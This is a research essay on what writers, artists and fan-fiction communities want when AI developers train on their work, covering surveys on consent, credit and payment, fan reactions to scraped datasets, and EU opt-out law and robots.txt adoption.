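Among people who took a side on each question, 97% wanted to be asked, 97% wanted credit and 96% wanted payment. The first three rows put payment at the top and credit at the bottom, but they are a poor basis for ranking the demands because the payment question allowed only yes or no, so people with doubts had to pick a side.

The answers also overlap heavily. At most 26% of the writers surveyed can have not said yes to one or more of the three questions, so at least 73% wanted permission, credit and payment.

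ALCS didn't ask writers whether they would accept training on certain conditions, although Publishers Weekly, a trade magazine, reported that authors were not necessarily opposed to it "provided that they had given permission (91%)", received fair payment and got credit. A writer who planned to refuse every request could still say that developers should ask, and the payment question didn't mention fairness. The last two rows come closer to measuring what writers would agree to. Support was 81% when ALCS offered money and described individual deals as unworkable, but only 48% when it asked about a licence "permitting works to be used to train AI systems". ALCS highlights the 81% in its summary and gives the 48% only in the data at the end. It hopes to run such a licence, so it has an interest in the answer.

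The magazine opens with the figure that only 7% had given permission. That is 73 people from a much smaller group, the 1,046 who believed that developers had already trained on their work. Another 17% of that group didn't know whether they or their publisher had agreed.

Writing was not the main occupation of 56% of the respondents, and 30% were academics. People who join a society that collects payments may also care more about payment than other writers do. Still, few surveys separate the demands even this well. Literary Hub's *More than a third of translators think they've already lost work* describes a survey by another British writers' group, the Society of Authors, in which 95% wanted to be asked for consent and 94% wanted "credit and compensation". The 94% figure combines two demands, so it is unclear how many respondents wanted only one of them.

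### Why some creators refuse credit

Campaigners often group these demands as the "three Cs" of consent, credit and compensation, a phrase coined in 2017 for protecting Indigenous peoples' cultural property. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers to find out whether the phrase fits AI training. They recruited the participants through personal contacts, referrals from other participants, and adverts on the freelancing site Fiverr.

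All 20 wanted payment if companies trained models on their work, though many employees thought their salary was enough while they stayed in the job. Almost all wanted companies to ask them first, but only some wanted credit.

Some of those who didn't want credit thought their names were too little known to matter. Some employees thought any credit belonged to their company. Others worried about what a model might produce. A product designer said he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his work. An industrial designer said a creation can have effects its maker never expected, and mentioned the inventor of the Keurig coffee machine, who came to regret the waste it caused.

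The 308 people who said no to credit gave ALCS similar explanations. Many wanted nothing to do with AI, including one who wrote, "I don't want my name associated with garbage". Others saw no point in credit, since a model learns from thousands of writers. One thought that anyone "(or anything)" should be free to read and learn from an author's books, so presumably didn't think credit was owed.

A fantasy novelist interviewed for *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2024) liked the idea of credit but couldn't imagine a user stopping to read 864,000 names. A fan-fiction writer in the same study suggested crediting the works that most influenced each output. That would make credit visible, but developers usually can't tell which works those are.

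These objections make it hard to treat credit as the basic demand from which the others follow. When someone reposts the lighthouse drawing with the illustrator's name, viewers learn who made it, and the illustrator gains recognition. If a developer puts the same name beside an AI-generated picture, viewers may think the illustrator made or approved a picture that the illustrator has never seen. Credit for training may therefore bring the illustrator very little recognition and some of the blame for the generated picture.

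Refusing credit seems to be rare, however. Only 2% of the ALCS respondents said no to it, and Kyi and colleagues help explain why people refuse but don't report how many of their interviewees did. The stronger evidence against credit as the basic demand is that 96% of the ALCS respondents still wanted payment without it. ALCS didn't ask whether credit would be enough without payment, though at least one respondent said they cared more about acknowledgement than money.

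### Visual artists and money

Many visual artists don't ask for money. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 459 adults who identified as artists, drawn from a convenience sample and then a commercial survey panel. About 80% thought developers should have to disclose in detail the art they train on. On payment, 51% said they didn't need any. The most common single answer, at 23%, was that they didn't need to profit but didn't want for-profit companies to profit either.

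Lovato and colleagues describe the 51% as people who cared about who was profiting. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) gives a more detailed breakdown of 252 artists' answers to what appears to be the same question, and its figures suggest that this description fits only about half of the 51%. About 27% wanted no payment but ruled out profit by companies or by anyone, while 25% would donate their work or said they needed no profit. Another 35% chose a fee, a share of revenue or a tax on AI. The first two groups both turned down payment, but artists who would donate their work would let a developer use it, while those who would keep companies away from it would refuse.

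Kyi and colleagues' interviewees all wanted payment. The contrast with the larger survey probably has a lot to do with who took part, since the interviewees all worked professionally, while anyone who identified as an artist could join the survey. Similarly, among the writers Gero and colleagues studied, those who earned most of their income from creative writing were the most likely to want payment. A poet who had made $20 from poetry in a lifetime felt ambivalent about AI's effect on their career.

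How researchers recruit artists can also affect how hostile those artists appear. In the survey by Lovato and colleagues, 45% called AI art models a positive development in art, although 62% saw them as a threat to art workers. By contrast, 99% of the 378 professional visual artists surveyed in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) disliked generative AI. The researchers recruited 35 of them at a convention or through trusted artists, and the rest through online communities, where applicants had to provide evidence such as a portfolio. Invitations spread through the social network of the lead author, who is also an illustrator, and described a study of AI's effects on the workplace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views. Opinions may also have hardened in the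 roughly two years between the surveys.

People can dislike AI without wanting to be asked for permission, so the 99% figure doesn't directly measure views on consent. A few comments do link dislike of AI to consent. One illustrator had tried the image generator Midjourney but stopped after learning that the company used art without artists' permission.

### What changes the answer

To get a wide range of opinion, Gero and colleagues interviewed 33 writers in the United States and Canada, including novelists, poets and fan-fiction writers. They recruited them through their own networks, cold emails, referrals and online forums, including some for writers who use AI. Most of the writers didn't object in principle to training AI on creative writing, but their answers depended on who would do it and why.

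Many of the writers distinguished between companies that could afford to pay and non-profit organisations. Several would gladly contribute to a model that helped people learn to read, or taught people without access to other education, but they doubted that anyone could hold a developer to such a purpose. The fantasy novelist would consider agreeing if nobody could use the model to compete with her, but she called that "an impossible ask" because users would lie.

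**Work for an employer.** Employees were fairly relaxed about training on things they had made at work. One software engineer said the company owned the code because it had paid for it. They felt differently about personal projects. The product designer who didn't "really care" about his work designs said he would be "mad" if someone trained on his personal ones. Kyi and colleagues conclude that payment for personal work may not be enough without consent. If a developer licensed the lighthouse drawing from a studio that had employed the illustrator, the developer could have all the permission the law requires without asking the illustrator.

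**Freedom to refuse.** An engineer at another large company said of his employer, "we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". A freelancer who needs the next commission may have little more choice than he does. Some of the established novelists in Gero and colleagues' study pointed out that new authors are in a similar position when they sign a publishing contract.

Low incomes probably make refusal harder. *Precarity and Solidarity* (Lamb, Brown and Grossman, 2024) surveyed 137 writers who had at some point earned money from prose fiction, recruited through writers' chat groups, the social network Bluesky and personal referrals. Queer and disabled writers were heavily overrepresented, probably because the lead author is openly both, so the researchers made them the focus of the study. The 54 writers who were both queer and disabled had a median writing income of about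 $700 a year, compared with $3,000 for the other 75 writers in the comparison. Of the queer and disabled writers, 72% thought AI's effects were very negative, compared with 52% of the others.

Lamb and colleagues have so far analysed the written comments of 16 of the 54 participants. These writers considered generative AI unethical because developers had trained it on copyrighted work without permission, and they used informal pressure to discourage publishers from adopting it. The researchers didn't ask them to choose between credit, permission and payment. The findings suggest that those with the most reason to worry about AI may be the least able to turn down a contract that allows training.

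A programmer told Kyi and colleagues that he was fairly comfortable with AI training because the tools weren't very powerful, but would be much more reluctant if they threatened his job prospects. The interviews are old by AI standards, and he may have changed his mind. Kyi and colleagues recommend that companies ask for consent again as the technology advances, but they don't think a later refusal should force a company to remove work from a model it has already trained.

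**Recognisable style.** Writers expect other writers to learn from them and sometimes to imitate them. A romance novelist said her favourite book had shaped her best work, but that it had come "through" her, whereas she expected ChatGPT to mimic her badly. In the ALCS survey, 71% worried about AI copying their style, though one historian worried more about theft of content. In the breakdown of 252 artists' answers, 44% thought AI-generated work in their style should be their property, while 36% disagreed.

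Writers who rely on AI tools seem less concerned about how those tools are trained. According to Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025), nearly all non-users in one survey were concerned about tools trained on copyrighted text, compared with 61% of advanced users. Using the tools may have eased their concerns, or writers with fewer objections may have been more willing to start using them.

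### Can payment replace permission?

Developers use too many works to negotiate over each one, which is a practical reason for paying creators without asking each of them, as in the radio-style scheme that the Australian focus groups liked. Among ALCS respondents, 81% would join a paid scheme, which suggests that a collective arrangement could attract wide support among writers.

Payment may also do more than permission to address the loss of income that many creators fear. If the illustrator refuses permission, a developer can leave out the lighthouse drawing and still build a model that takes commissions away from illustrators, including the one who refused. One writer whom Gero and colleagues interviewed proposed a grant or a tax to offset the disruption to the whole profession, which would help even people whose work the developer never used.

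Many creators would not accept AI training on their work even if they were paid. Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025) surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors in late 2024 for *Australian Authors’ Sentiment on Generative AI*. The society distributed the survey and encouraged members to take part, and the researchers offered three $200 prizes. With or without compensation, 79% would not allow training on their existing works, and 77% would not allow it on future works. Liang and colleagues would have expected more willingness to license older works if the objection were purely commercial.

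Comments in the ALCS survey help explain such refusals. One writer said the right to refuse was "more important to me than payment". Another asked, "How can I choose compensation for something I don't agree with?" A scriptwriter feared that accepting money would mean helping to train a replacement.

The 79% who would refuse in Australia and the 81% who would join a paid scheme in Britain were answering different questions. Liang and colleagues asked whether people would allow training. ALCS asked whether they wanted a share of any money it secured where individual licensing wasn't viable. Someone who would refuse if given the choice could still accept payment when they had none. One ALCS respondent said that payment could only be "compensation for theft, not an implied retrospective licence". If many others feel this way, developers can't treat accepting payment as evidence of consent. The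 British sample also included many more academics.

Some of the 79% might accept a real offer, since they lost nothing by refusing a hypothetical one with no contract or stated sum. But the prices others asked for suggest that many offers would be too low for them. About half of the authors who would license existing works for money wanted at least $1,000 per work, though these figures come from only about 67 people. A company could afford that price for a few thousand books, but not for the open web. The nearly six billion pictures in LAION-5B alone would cost almost $6 trillion.

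Several of the writers in Gero and colleagues' study expected far less. One said that if a contribution was worth 23 cents, "I don't actually want a check for 23 cents". Another thought that such a small sum wouldn't count as compensation. A collective scheme could therefore fail to satisfy people who want a meaningful income or those who want to refuse.

Some writers seem to want a licensing scheme that they can opt out of. In the ALCS survey, 72% would expect to be able to opt out of any such scheme. To do so, they would need to know which works a developer had used, and 77% did not know whether theirs had been. Awareness may have grown since then. In a later survey of 258 British novelists, described in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 59% said they knew that developers had trained on their work without permission or payment.

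### Which demands resemble attribution norms?

Naming the maker when a model's output closely follows one work is most like crediting a repost. There is a particular picture or passage, an audience that might admire it, and a place for the name. A long list of training sources is less like crediting a repost, because few people would read it. Publishing the list would still help creators check whether a company had used their work, but that serves accountability more than recognition.

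The demand for permission also has a precedent. Some fans expect others to ask before writing a sequel, and some Threadless designers expect the same before anyone reuses part of a design. In those communities, the person asking usually has one project in mind. A poet in Gero and colleagues' study would be much more interested in contributing if developers explained what they intended to produce and why they wanted the work. A developer building a general-purpose model can't describe every use in advance, so creators who want to approve particular uses are asking for more control than these norms usually give them.

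The norms give less support to payment, since fans mostly share their work for free and objected when FanLib tried to profit from it. The artists who would give up payment as long as companies don't profit hold a similar view. A royalty for each use is closer to a professional writer's contract, and the romance novelist compared training to selling foreign rights, which a publisher would have to negotiate.

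A creator's claim to own everything a model produces in their style goes furthest beyond attribution, because fans who credit an artist for inspiration don't normally give that artist ownership of the new drawing.

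## Do attribution norms predict views on AI training?

Attribution norms might predict views on AI training, but no published study appears to have asked the same people about both uncredited reposts and AI training. People's demands in the two cases match only partly. In both, people dislike outsiders who profit from others' work. But adding a name usually settles a complaint about a repost, whereas fans have objected to a training dataset that listed them as authors.

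### Asking the same people both questions

*Fanfiction in the Age of AI* (Alfassi, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 157 fan-fiction readers and writers. It is one of the nearest things to a test of whether individuals' views on attribution and AI training go together. The questions covered reading AI-written stories and using AI tools, but not crediting other fans. Some participants objected to training without consent when describing their worries in their own words, but the paper doesn't report how many.

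It found that writers with more than ten years in fandom were less willing to accept AI in the writing process than those with one to five years. This is consistent with people absorbing a community's norms over time and those norms turning them against AI. But the long-standing members were probably also older, and the evidence is indirect because accepting AI as a writing tool is different from accepting AI training.

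Without a study of the same people, it is tempting to combine two polls. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people want reposters to give credit and 90 want AI developers to get consent. At least 80 people must then hold both views, whatever the connection between them:

| People who hold both views | Share wanting consent among the 90 who want credit | Share wanting consent among the 10 who don't | Connection between the views |
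|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 89% | 100% | Slightly negative |
| 81 | 90% | 90% | None |
| 85 | 94% | 50% | Fairly strong |
| 90 | 100% | 0% | Perfect |

If 90% of people want credit and 90% want consent, 81% would want both even if the two views were unrelated, so that 81% wouldn't be evidence of a link. The best evidence would come from the 10% who don't care about credit, but a survey of 200 people would include only about 20 of them.

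Support for crediting creators and support for requiring consent for AI training are probably both common, at least in creative communities. This means that one predicts the other only in the loosest sense, in which any popular opinion predicts any other. In that sense, 90% of people wanting clean drinking water would predict views on AI training just as well.

### Comparing the demands

Attribution norms could still be informative if people ask the same things of developers as they ask of each other. The table compares the norms of the fan and design communities with views that are common among creators:

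| | Norms about reuse | Views on AI training | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Name the maker | Most want it, but some refuse it | Partly |
| Permission | Ask before some kinds of reuse, such as a sequel to another fan's story | Ask before any training | Partly |
| Payment | Fans mostly share for free | Most professionals want it | No |
| Commercial use | Outsiders shouldn't profit from fans' work | Non-profit projects are more acceptable than commercial ones | Yes |
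| Scale | Usually one picture or story at a time | Millions of works at once | No |
| Membership | Fans owe each other more than they owe studios | Developers are outsiders, but still owe something to creators | Partly |
| Visible copy | Usually present, with room for a name | Usually absent | No |

Attribution norms and views on AI training match most closely on commercial use. *AO3 vs AI*, a post on the website of Canada's Allard School of Law, attributes much of fans' anger about training to the fact that they make their work for enjoyment, not money. The biggest difference is that training leaves no visible copy to compare with the original picture.

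Without a settled norm, people look for comparisons. Six of the 33 writers whom Gero and colleagues interviewed compared training to having their words appear without credit in someone else's work. Three compared it to fan fiction about their novel, and three to a film or stage adaptation. Film studios normally buy the rights to a novel, while fans normally write about it without asking permission. A writer's views on training may therefore depend more on which comparison seems right to them than on how strongly they believe in credit.

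None of the comparisons fits perfectly, partly because they all involve a human reader. Whenever the writers mentioned a reader or an audience, they meant people, and they expected people who used their work to give them some mixture of credit, payment and control, or at least a sign that someone had read and admired it.

Some creators describe AI training in terms of credit even when their complaint is about permission. The queer and disabled writers whose comments Lamb and colleagues analysed considered any use of a large language model plagiarism. A writer can ordinarily avoid plagiarism by naming the source, but these writers objected to the lack of permission, so a list of authors probably wouldn't have satisfied them.

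### When fan fiction becomes training data

Fan writers are the best group for comparing views on attribution with views on AI training, because researchers have studied their credit norms in detail and developers have trained models on their stories. Many post on Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit site with more than 15 million works.

The Organization for Transformative Works, which runs AO3, set out its position in May 2023 in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*. In December 2022, after learning that Common Crawl's web archive included AO3 stories, it had asked Common Crawl not to copy the site again, but it could do nothing about existing copies. Its legal committee had told the U.S. Copyright Office that users should be able to opt out of AI training. It also confirmed that people could post AI-generated stories on AO3, because the site aims to preserve every kind of fan work.

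The first 15 comment threads under the statement are mostly critical. Several commenters called AI-generated stories stolen work. One wrote that models relied on writers' "non consensual labour" and that the organisation should demand an opt-in rule. A few people defended it, and one pointed out that fair use is "a legal position, not a moral one". Nobody in these threads asked developers to credit fan writers.

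People who comment on a statement like this are probably unusually upset, and many were angrier about AI-generated stories on AO3 than about training. Still, in a community that treats uncredited reposts as plagiarism, someone would probably have mentioned credit if the lack of it were the main problem.

A later and more revealing dispute involved a dataset of about 12.6 million stories from Archive of Our Own, described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*. Each entry included the full text, title and author, so the dataset gave credit in a narrow sense. Fans were still furious, and Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, a page on a fan-run wiki, records that they condemned the use of works without their creators' consent. Hugging Face disabled access to the AO3 dataset after receiving a copyright complaint. Related datasets covered several art sites,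 including 49,382 artworks from PaperDemon.

Many AO3 users responded by locking their stories so that only people with accounts could read them. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer, because a writer who locks a story loses some readers, and recognition is the main reward for most fan writers. But the wiki doesn't include the number of users who did this. The author field is also a weak test of whether credit would satisfy fans, since few readers would see a name in a data file.

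### Consent without a byline

*FICSIM* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses long, recent stories to test how well AI models recognise similarities in plot, theme and style. AO3 lets academic researchers collect information about stories, but the team also asked each writer for permission to include the text.

AO3 has no private messages, so the researchers left a comment on each story they hoped to use, with a link to an explanation and a consent form. They promised not to train models on the stories, to require the same promise from anyone who downloaded the dataset, and to remove a story whenever its author asked. They also replaced each author's pseudonym with a number.

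The final dataset contains 90 stories, whose authors agreed to a use that gave them control but no public credit. Anonymity may even have been an advantage for anyone who writes under a pseudonym. But the authors agreed only to let researchers test models on their stories, and some may have agreed because training was banned.

Johnson and colleagues don't report how many authors they asked or how many agreed, so we can't tell from the 90 stories how common this attitude is. Recruitment also ended early. AO3 staff had approved the recruitment comments, but the site later suspended the team's account for spam because every author had received the same message. The team appealed unsuccessfully, and after the suspension ended they chose not to resume because they didn't want to add to the tension between fans and AI researchers.

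Fans disagree about AI. Fanlore's *AI generated* records a dispute between fans who see AI-generated fan works as akin to plagiarism and others who sympathise with AO3's policy, partly because nobody can reliably detect such works. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, studied 2.1 million user-made chatbots and linked about one in four to a fandom. These users may not be the people who write on AO3, but many fans clearly enjoy generative AI. Hostility has also continued. The Verge's *The fanfiction community is at war with AI — and itself* describes a 2026 campaign to expose writers who use AI, with methods that could easily implicate innocent people.

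### Why forums restrict AI images

If missing credit were a major reason for opposing AI, it should appear in the rules that communities write about AI images. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected 4,458 rules about AI from Reddit forums. About 57% of the rules concerned images or art, and 55% banned some kind of AI content outright. The most common reasons in the rules were about the quality and authenticity of posts:

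| Reason in the rule | Share of AI rules |
|---|---|
| Low quality | 13% |
| Inauthentic | 12% |
| Low effort | 11% |
| Not original content | 7% |
| Spam | 3% |
| Ethics | 3% |

The researchers had no separate category for missing consent or missing credit. Their "ethics" category comes closest, and their example of it is a rule that cites film director Hayao Miyazaki's opposition to AI. Many rules gave no reason. The shares for the 11 categories of reason add up to 57%, and some rules gave more than one, so at least 43% of the rules gave no reason in any of these categories.

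Attribution matters in art forums, where 26% of AI rules also dealt with copyright or piracy, compared with 16% of AI rules overall. These rules are mainly about crediting work properly and posting original content. They cover what members owe each other, so a forum could have one without taking a position on how developers should get their training data.

Rules are also an imperfect guide to what a community values. Moderators tend to write them after something has gone wrong, so a forum whose members all dislike AI may never need a rule against it. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) found that 24 of 57 art forums banned AI images and the other 33 did not mention them. The forums with bans had about three times as many posts whose authors admitted using AI. Moderators may have introduced the bans because of these posts, or those forums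 may just be busier.

Other forums welcome AI. According to *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), one forum for AI art forbids members from questioning whether an image came from an AI tool, and another accepts only AI-generated images. The rules focus on posts, perhaps partly because moderators can remove images from a forum but not from a company's training data.

### Other reasons to object to training

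A person can want developers to ask for permission for reasons such as privacy, without caring much about credit. A writer interviewed by Gero and colleagues had published work at different stages of a gender transition. The writer was comfortable with people reading it online, where the date and surroundings gave it context, but feared that others could use a model's version against their community. Attaching the writer's name to that output could make the problem worse. Privacy seems to be a minor concern in fandom, though, since only 10 of 156 fans surveyed by Alfassi and colleagues raised either data privacy or AI's effect on the environment.

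Some people also object to AI training because they fear losing work. One romance novelist had asked a financial adviser how soon she could retire, because she expected AI to make it harder to earn a living. This fear can't explain why people object to training on stories they give away for free, but in the same fan survey, 83% worried that AI-generated stories would flood fan-fiction sites and could overshadow human ones, and 76% saw a danger to the social side of fandom.

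Many people also distrust AI companies. A novelist told Gero and colleagues that AI developers were behaving like Uber and Google Maps, which the novelist said had acted first and waited to see who would object. Gero and colleagues conclude that the writers worried more about power imbalances than about the technology.

Identity can lead people to oppose or welcome AI training on their work. Many of the queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) did not want developers to include their art in training data, even though leaving it out could make queer people less visible in AI-generated images. Two writers in Gero and colleagues' study were enthusiastic about contributing because models lacked work by people of their racial background.

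All these people might tell a pollster that AI companies should ask first, but they would disagree about what would make training acceptable. For many of them, being credited by name would have little to do with it.

### Expectations from the original setting

Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, helps explain why people might object both to an uncredited repost and to a dataset that lists its authors. Its central idea is that people should judge a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. In *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023) explain that sharing information outside its intended setting violates privacy when it defies that setting's norms.

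The theory doesn't divide everything into public and private. Someone who talks to a journalist can usually expect to see their words in print, but would feel betrayed if a friend secretly recorded them saying the same thing over coffee. Likewise, people who post on a public website may still have expectations about who will use their posts and how.

The illustrator posted the lighthouse drawing on a portfolio site so that people could see it and perhaps offer work. The stranger who reposted it without the illustrator's name still showed it to people, but broke the expectation of credit. Adding the name would largely fix that. A developer who trains on the drawing uses it to build a product that may compete with the illustrator for work, even if a list of sources includes the illustrator's name.

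AO3's policy follows similar reasoning. The site accepts copying for search engines, academic research and backups on the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, but tries to discourage large-scale collection for AI. These activities often rely on the same techniques, as the Organization for Transformative Works acknowledges, and differ mainly in what people do with the copies.

Contextual integrity is less helpful when expectations are unclear. Someone who posted a drawing in 2010 probably had no expectations about image generators. A developer could argue that people who post publicly have long known that search engines copy their pages. The illustrator could reply that a search engine sends visitors to the portfolio, while an image generator may give them a reason not to visit. Both appeal to the norms of the original setting, and the theory alone can't determine who is right. The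 theory is also designed for privacy, so it is less suited to a drawing of a lighthouse, which reveals little about anyone.

On this view, attribution norms are still useful evidence that people keep some expectations about pictures they post publicly, but the norms don't show what people expect about AI training.

### Are fans inconsistent?

Fans write about studios' characters without asking, but may demand that AI developers ask before using their stories. Their best defense against a charge of inconsistency is that power and profit matter. Gero and colleagues cite Busse and Farley (2013), in which fan writers explained that the norms between two fans differ from those between a fan and a professional because the balance of power is different. A fan who borrows a studio's characters usually makes no money and does the studio little harm. An AI company is far more powerful than the fans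 whose stories it uses, and it sells the resulting product.

This reply makes the two positions consistent, but it weakens the link with attribution. If power and profit explain the difference, fans' views on credit may not help much to predict their views on AI training. The reply is also less convincing from fans who believe that anyone may transform published work without permission. Some legal scholars apply that idea to AI and compare training to sampling in music. Lamb and colleagues found nobody with this view among the writers whose comments they analysed.

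Most people who copy pictures don't name the maker, but that doesn't necessarily make the norm too weak to predict views on AI training. The low rates of attribution come mostly from the open web, where people are often strangers, and people can expect others to follow a rule they break themselves.

This defence also has a weakness. If people follow the norm reliably only in close-knit groups, those groups can't show what the wider public expects. Views on training could have just as little effect on behaviour, because telling a pollster that companies should ask for consent takes almost no effort. The fans who locked their stories gave up some readers to act on their views, but most people who answer surveys never face that choice.

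### An experiment that could settle the matter

A survey experiment could show both whether the same people hold the two views and whether credit matters in the same way in both settings. It would need a random sample of the public, along with separate samples of fans and working illustrators. It could work like this:

1. Participants rate how wrong it is to repost a drawing without naming its maker. They then choose a picture to share with other participants, and the researchers record whether they look up and include the maker's name. This measures both what people say and what they do.
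2. Two weeks later, the same participants read short stories about someone using a picture, and rate how acceptable each use is. The delay makes them less likely to choose answers just to seem consistent.
3. The researchers randomly vary six details in the stories: whether a person reposts the picture or a developer trains on it, whether they name its maker, whether they ask first, whether they pay, whether they hope to profit, and whether the picture is a drawing or a family photo.
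4. Participants also answer questions about their work, their use of AI and their trust in technology companies.

Six details with two options each make 64 possible stories. Each person could read eight of them, chosen at random. The main explanations for opposition to training predict different results:

| Main reason for opposing training | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Belief in credit | Naming the maker makes training much more acceptable, especially to people who insist on credit for reposts |
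| Desire for control | Asking first matters much more than naming the maker |
| Desire for payment | Paying makes training acceptable even if nobody asked |
| Privacy | Training on the family photo is much less acceptable than training on the drawing |
| Fear of lost work | Illustrators object more than people whose jobs are safe |
| Distrust of companies | Non-profit training is much more acceptable |

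Several of these could be true at once, and the experiment could estimate how much each one matters.

The sample would have to be large because few people may be indifferent to credit. Suppose 10% of participants are indifferent, and 75% of them want developers to ask first, compared with 90% of everyone else. The researchers would need about 700 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the figures were 85% and 90%, they would need about 4,300. They could save money by using a short screening survey to find more people who don't care about credit.

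A link between insisting on credit and opposing AI training would not prove that one causes the other. Someone might do both because they dislike large companies. The researchers could compare people with similar levels of trust in companies, but the randomised stories would be a better test of whether credit itself matters. If naming the illustrator made reposts acceptable but hardly changed people's views on training, attribution norms would be a poor guide to what developers should do.

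Hypothetical stories can't show what creators would actually agree to. The researchers could instead invite the illustrators to submit a real drawing to a training dataset, randomly offering each of them credit, payment, both or neither. They could then calculate the share who agreed under each set of terms.

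## Do opt-out rules match what people expect?

Most creators say they want developers to ask before using their work, which opt-out rules don't require. Yet few website owners opt out, even where the law lets them. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million websites in five EU countries and found that fewer than 4% in each country refused AI training. The other owners haven't necessarily agreed to it. Many artists have never heard of the tools for refusing, and in the country with the highest opt-out rate, an e-commerce company had set most of the opt-outs for its customers.

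### How to refuse under European law

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including a commercial developer, copy it for text and data mining. Owners can opt out under Article 4(3) by expressly reserving this use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online material. A separate exception for scientific research has no opt-out.

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, requires companies that provide general-purpose models to identify and comply with these objections. A more detailed voluntary code of practice commits companies that sign it to following robots.txt and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*, any machine-readable opt-out that a European or international standards body adopts.

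A website can express an opt-out in several ways, including these:

- In robots.txt, the owner names a crawler and lists the pages it should not fetch. The lines `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /` tell OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from the whole site. The owner has to name every other AI crawler too, or shut out all crawlers, including those of search engines.
- With the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), the owner puts the objection in a separate file, in a page's code or in the technical information that a server sends with a page. The owner can also set out terms for particular uses.
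- Content Signals are extra lines in robots.txt that describe uses instead of crawlers. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced them in 2025. The line `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` allows search engines but refuses training by anyone.

The European Commission wants to publish a list of opt-outs that developers should recognise. It examined seven, but CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a summary from a picture agencies' association, describes strong disagreement. So does *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post from a project of the technology trade group CCIA. The first workshop, in June 2026, ended without agreement, and the Commission then delayed the second. The post calls the opt-out protocol TDMRep redundant and unworkable, and criticises the Commission for leaving technology trade associations out of the workshops.

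The Commission had still not published a list by October. That month, Creative Commons told the Commission in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was no agreed opt-out standard and that developers did not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. Creative Commons proposed a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs.

### What counts as machine-readable

A sentence in a site's terms of use that forbids AI training may have no legal effect, even though people can easily understand it and language models can now interpret it too. German law recognises an online opt-out only if it is machine-readable. Polish law also requires metadata, which a line in robots.txt alone may not provide. Slovak law doesn't specify a form, but courts have to interpret it in line with the directive.

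In the leading case, the German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* explains that LAION had downloaded one of his photos from a stock agency's website, whose terms prohibited automated downloading. In 2024, a Hamburg court remarked that ordinary wording like this might count as machine-readable. The appeal court rejected the opt-out in December 2025 because a machine could not read it (Preiss, 2025, *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals*). CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* reports that the court also allowed LAION to rely on both the general exception and the one for research. Germany's highest civil court is due to rule on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

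Even an opt-out in a valid format can fail if it omits some AI crawlers. In 2024, an Amsterdam court found that a robots.txt file barring only certain AI crawlers was not a sufficient opt-out in a dispute with a news-monitoring service. Many owners could have this problem. Among the sites in Lawenda's study that barred AI crawlers by name, the share that named only one company's crawlers ranged from 20% in Poland to 42% in Slovakia.

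Courts also disagree about whether the general exception covers training. A Munich court decided in November 2025 that it covers the copying needed to assemble a training dataset, but not the copying during training, according to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database. Under that ruling, a developer might need a licence even if the owner had not opted out.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice leaned the other way. The case, between a Hungarian publisher and Google, is the court's first on generative AI. Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. But his provisional view was that training involves copying, and that this copying neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms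 their owners. His opinion doesn't bind the court.

Privacy law may give website opt-outs a second role. EU data protection regulators have drafted guidance telling AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping through robots.txt or similar tools, according to Rijo (2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). Because the guidance is about personal data, it could help a parent whose child appears in a photo more than an illustrator with a drawing of a lighthouse.

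### Who sets the opt-outs?

In October 2026, Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl's web archive. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (1.3%) had an opt-out from AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

Lawenda then compared the files with the templates that website companies give their customers. If a file matched a template in which the company refuses AI training unless the site owner changes the setting, Lawenda counted the opt-out as a vendor default. Such defaults produced 78% of Czech opt-outs, so the remaining 22% covered only 0.84% of Czech sites (22% of 3.82%):

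| | Czech Republic | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that opt out | 3.82% | 0.70% |
| Share of opt-outs from vendor defaults | 78% | 15–20% |
| Sites that opt out by any other route | 0.84% | 0.56–0.60% |

The Czech rate is more than five times the German one, but without vendor defaults it is only about one and a half times as high. The result is similar in Lawenda's statistical model, where differences in the platforms that sites use account for about 90% of the gap.

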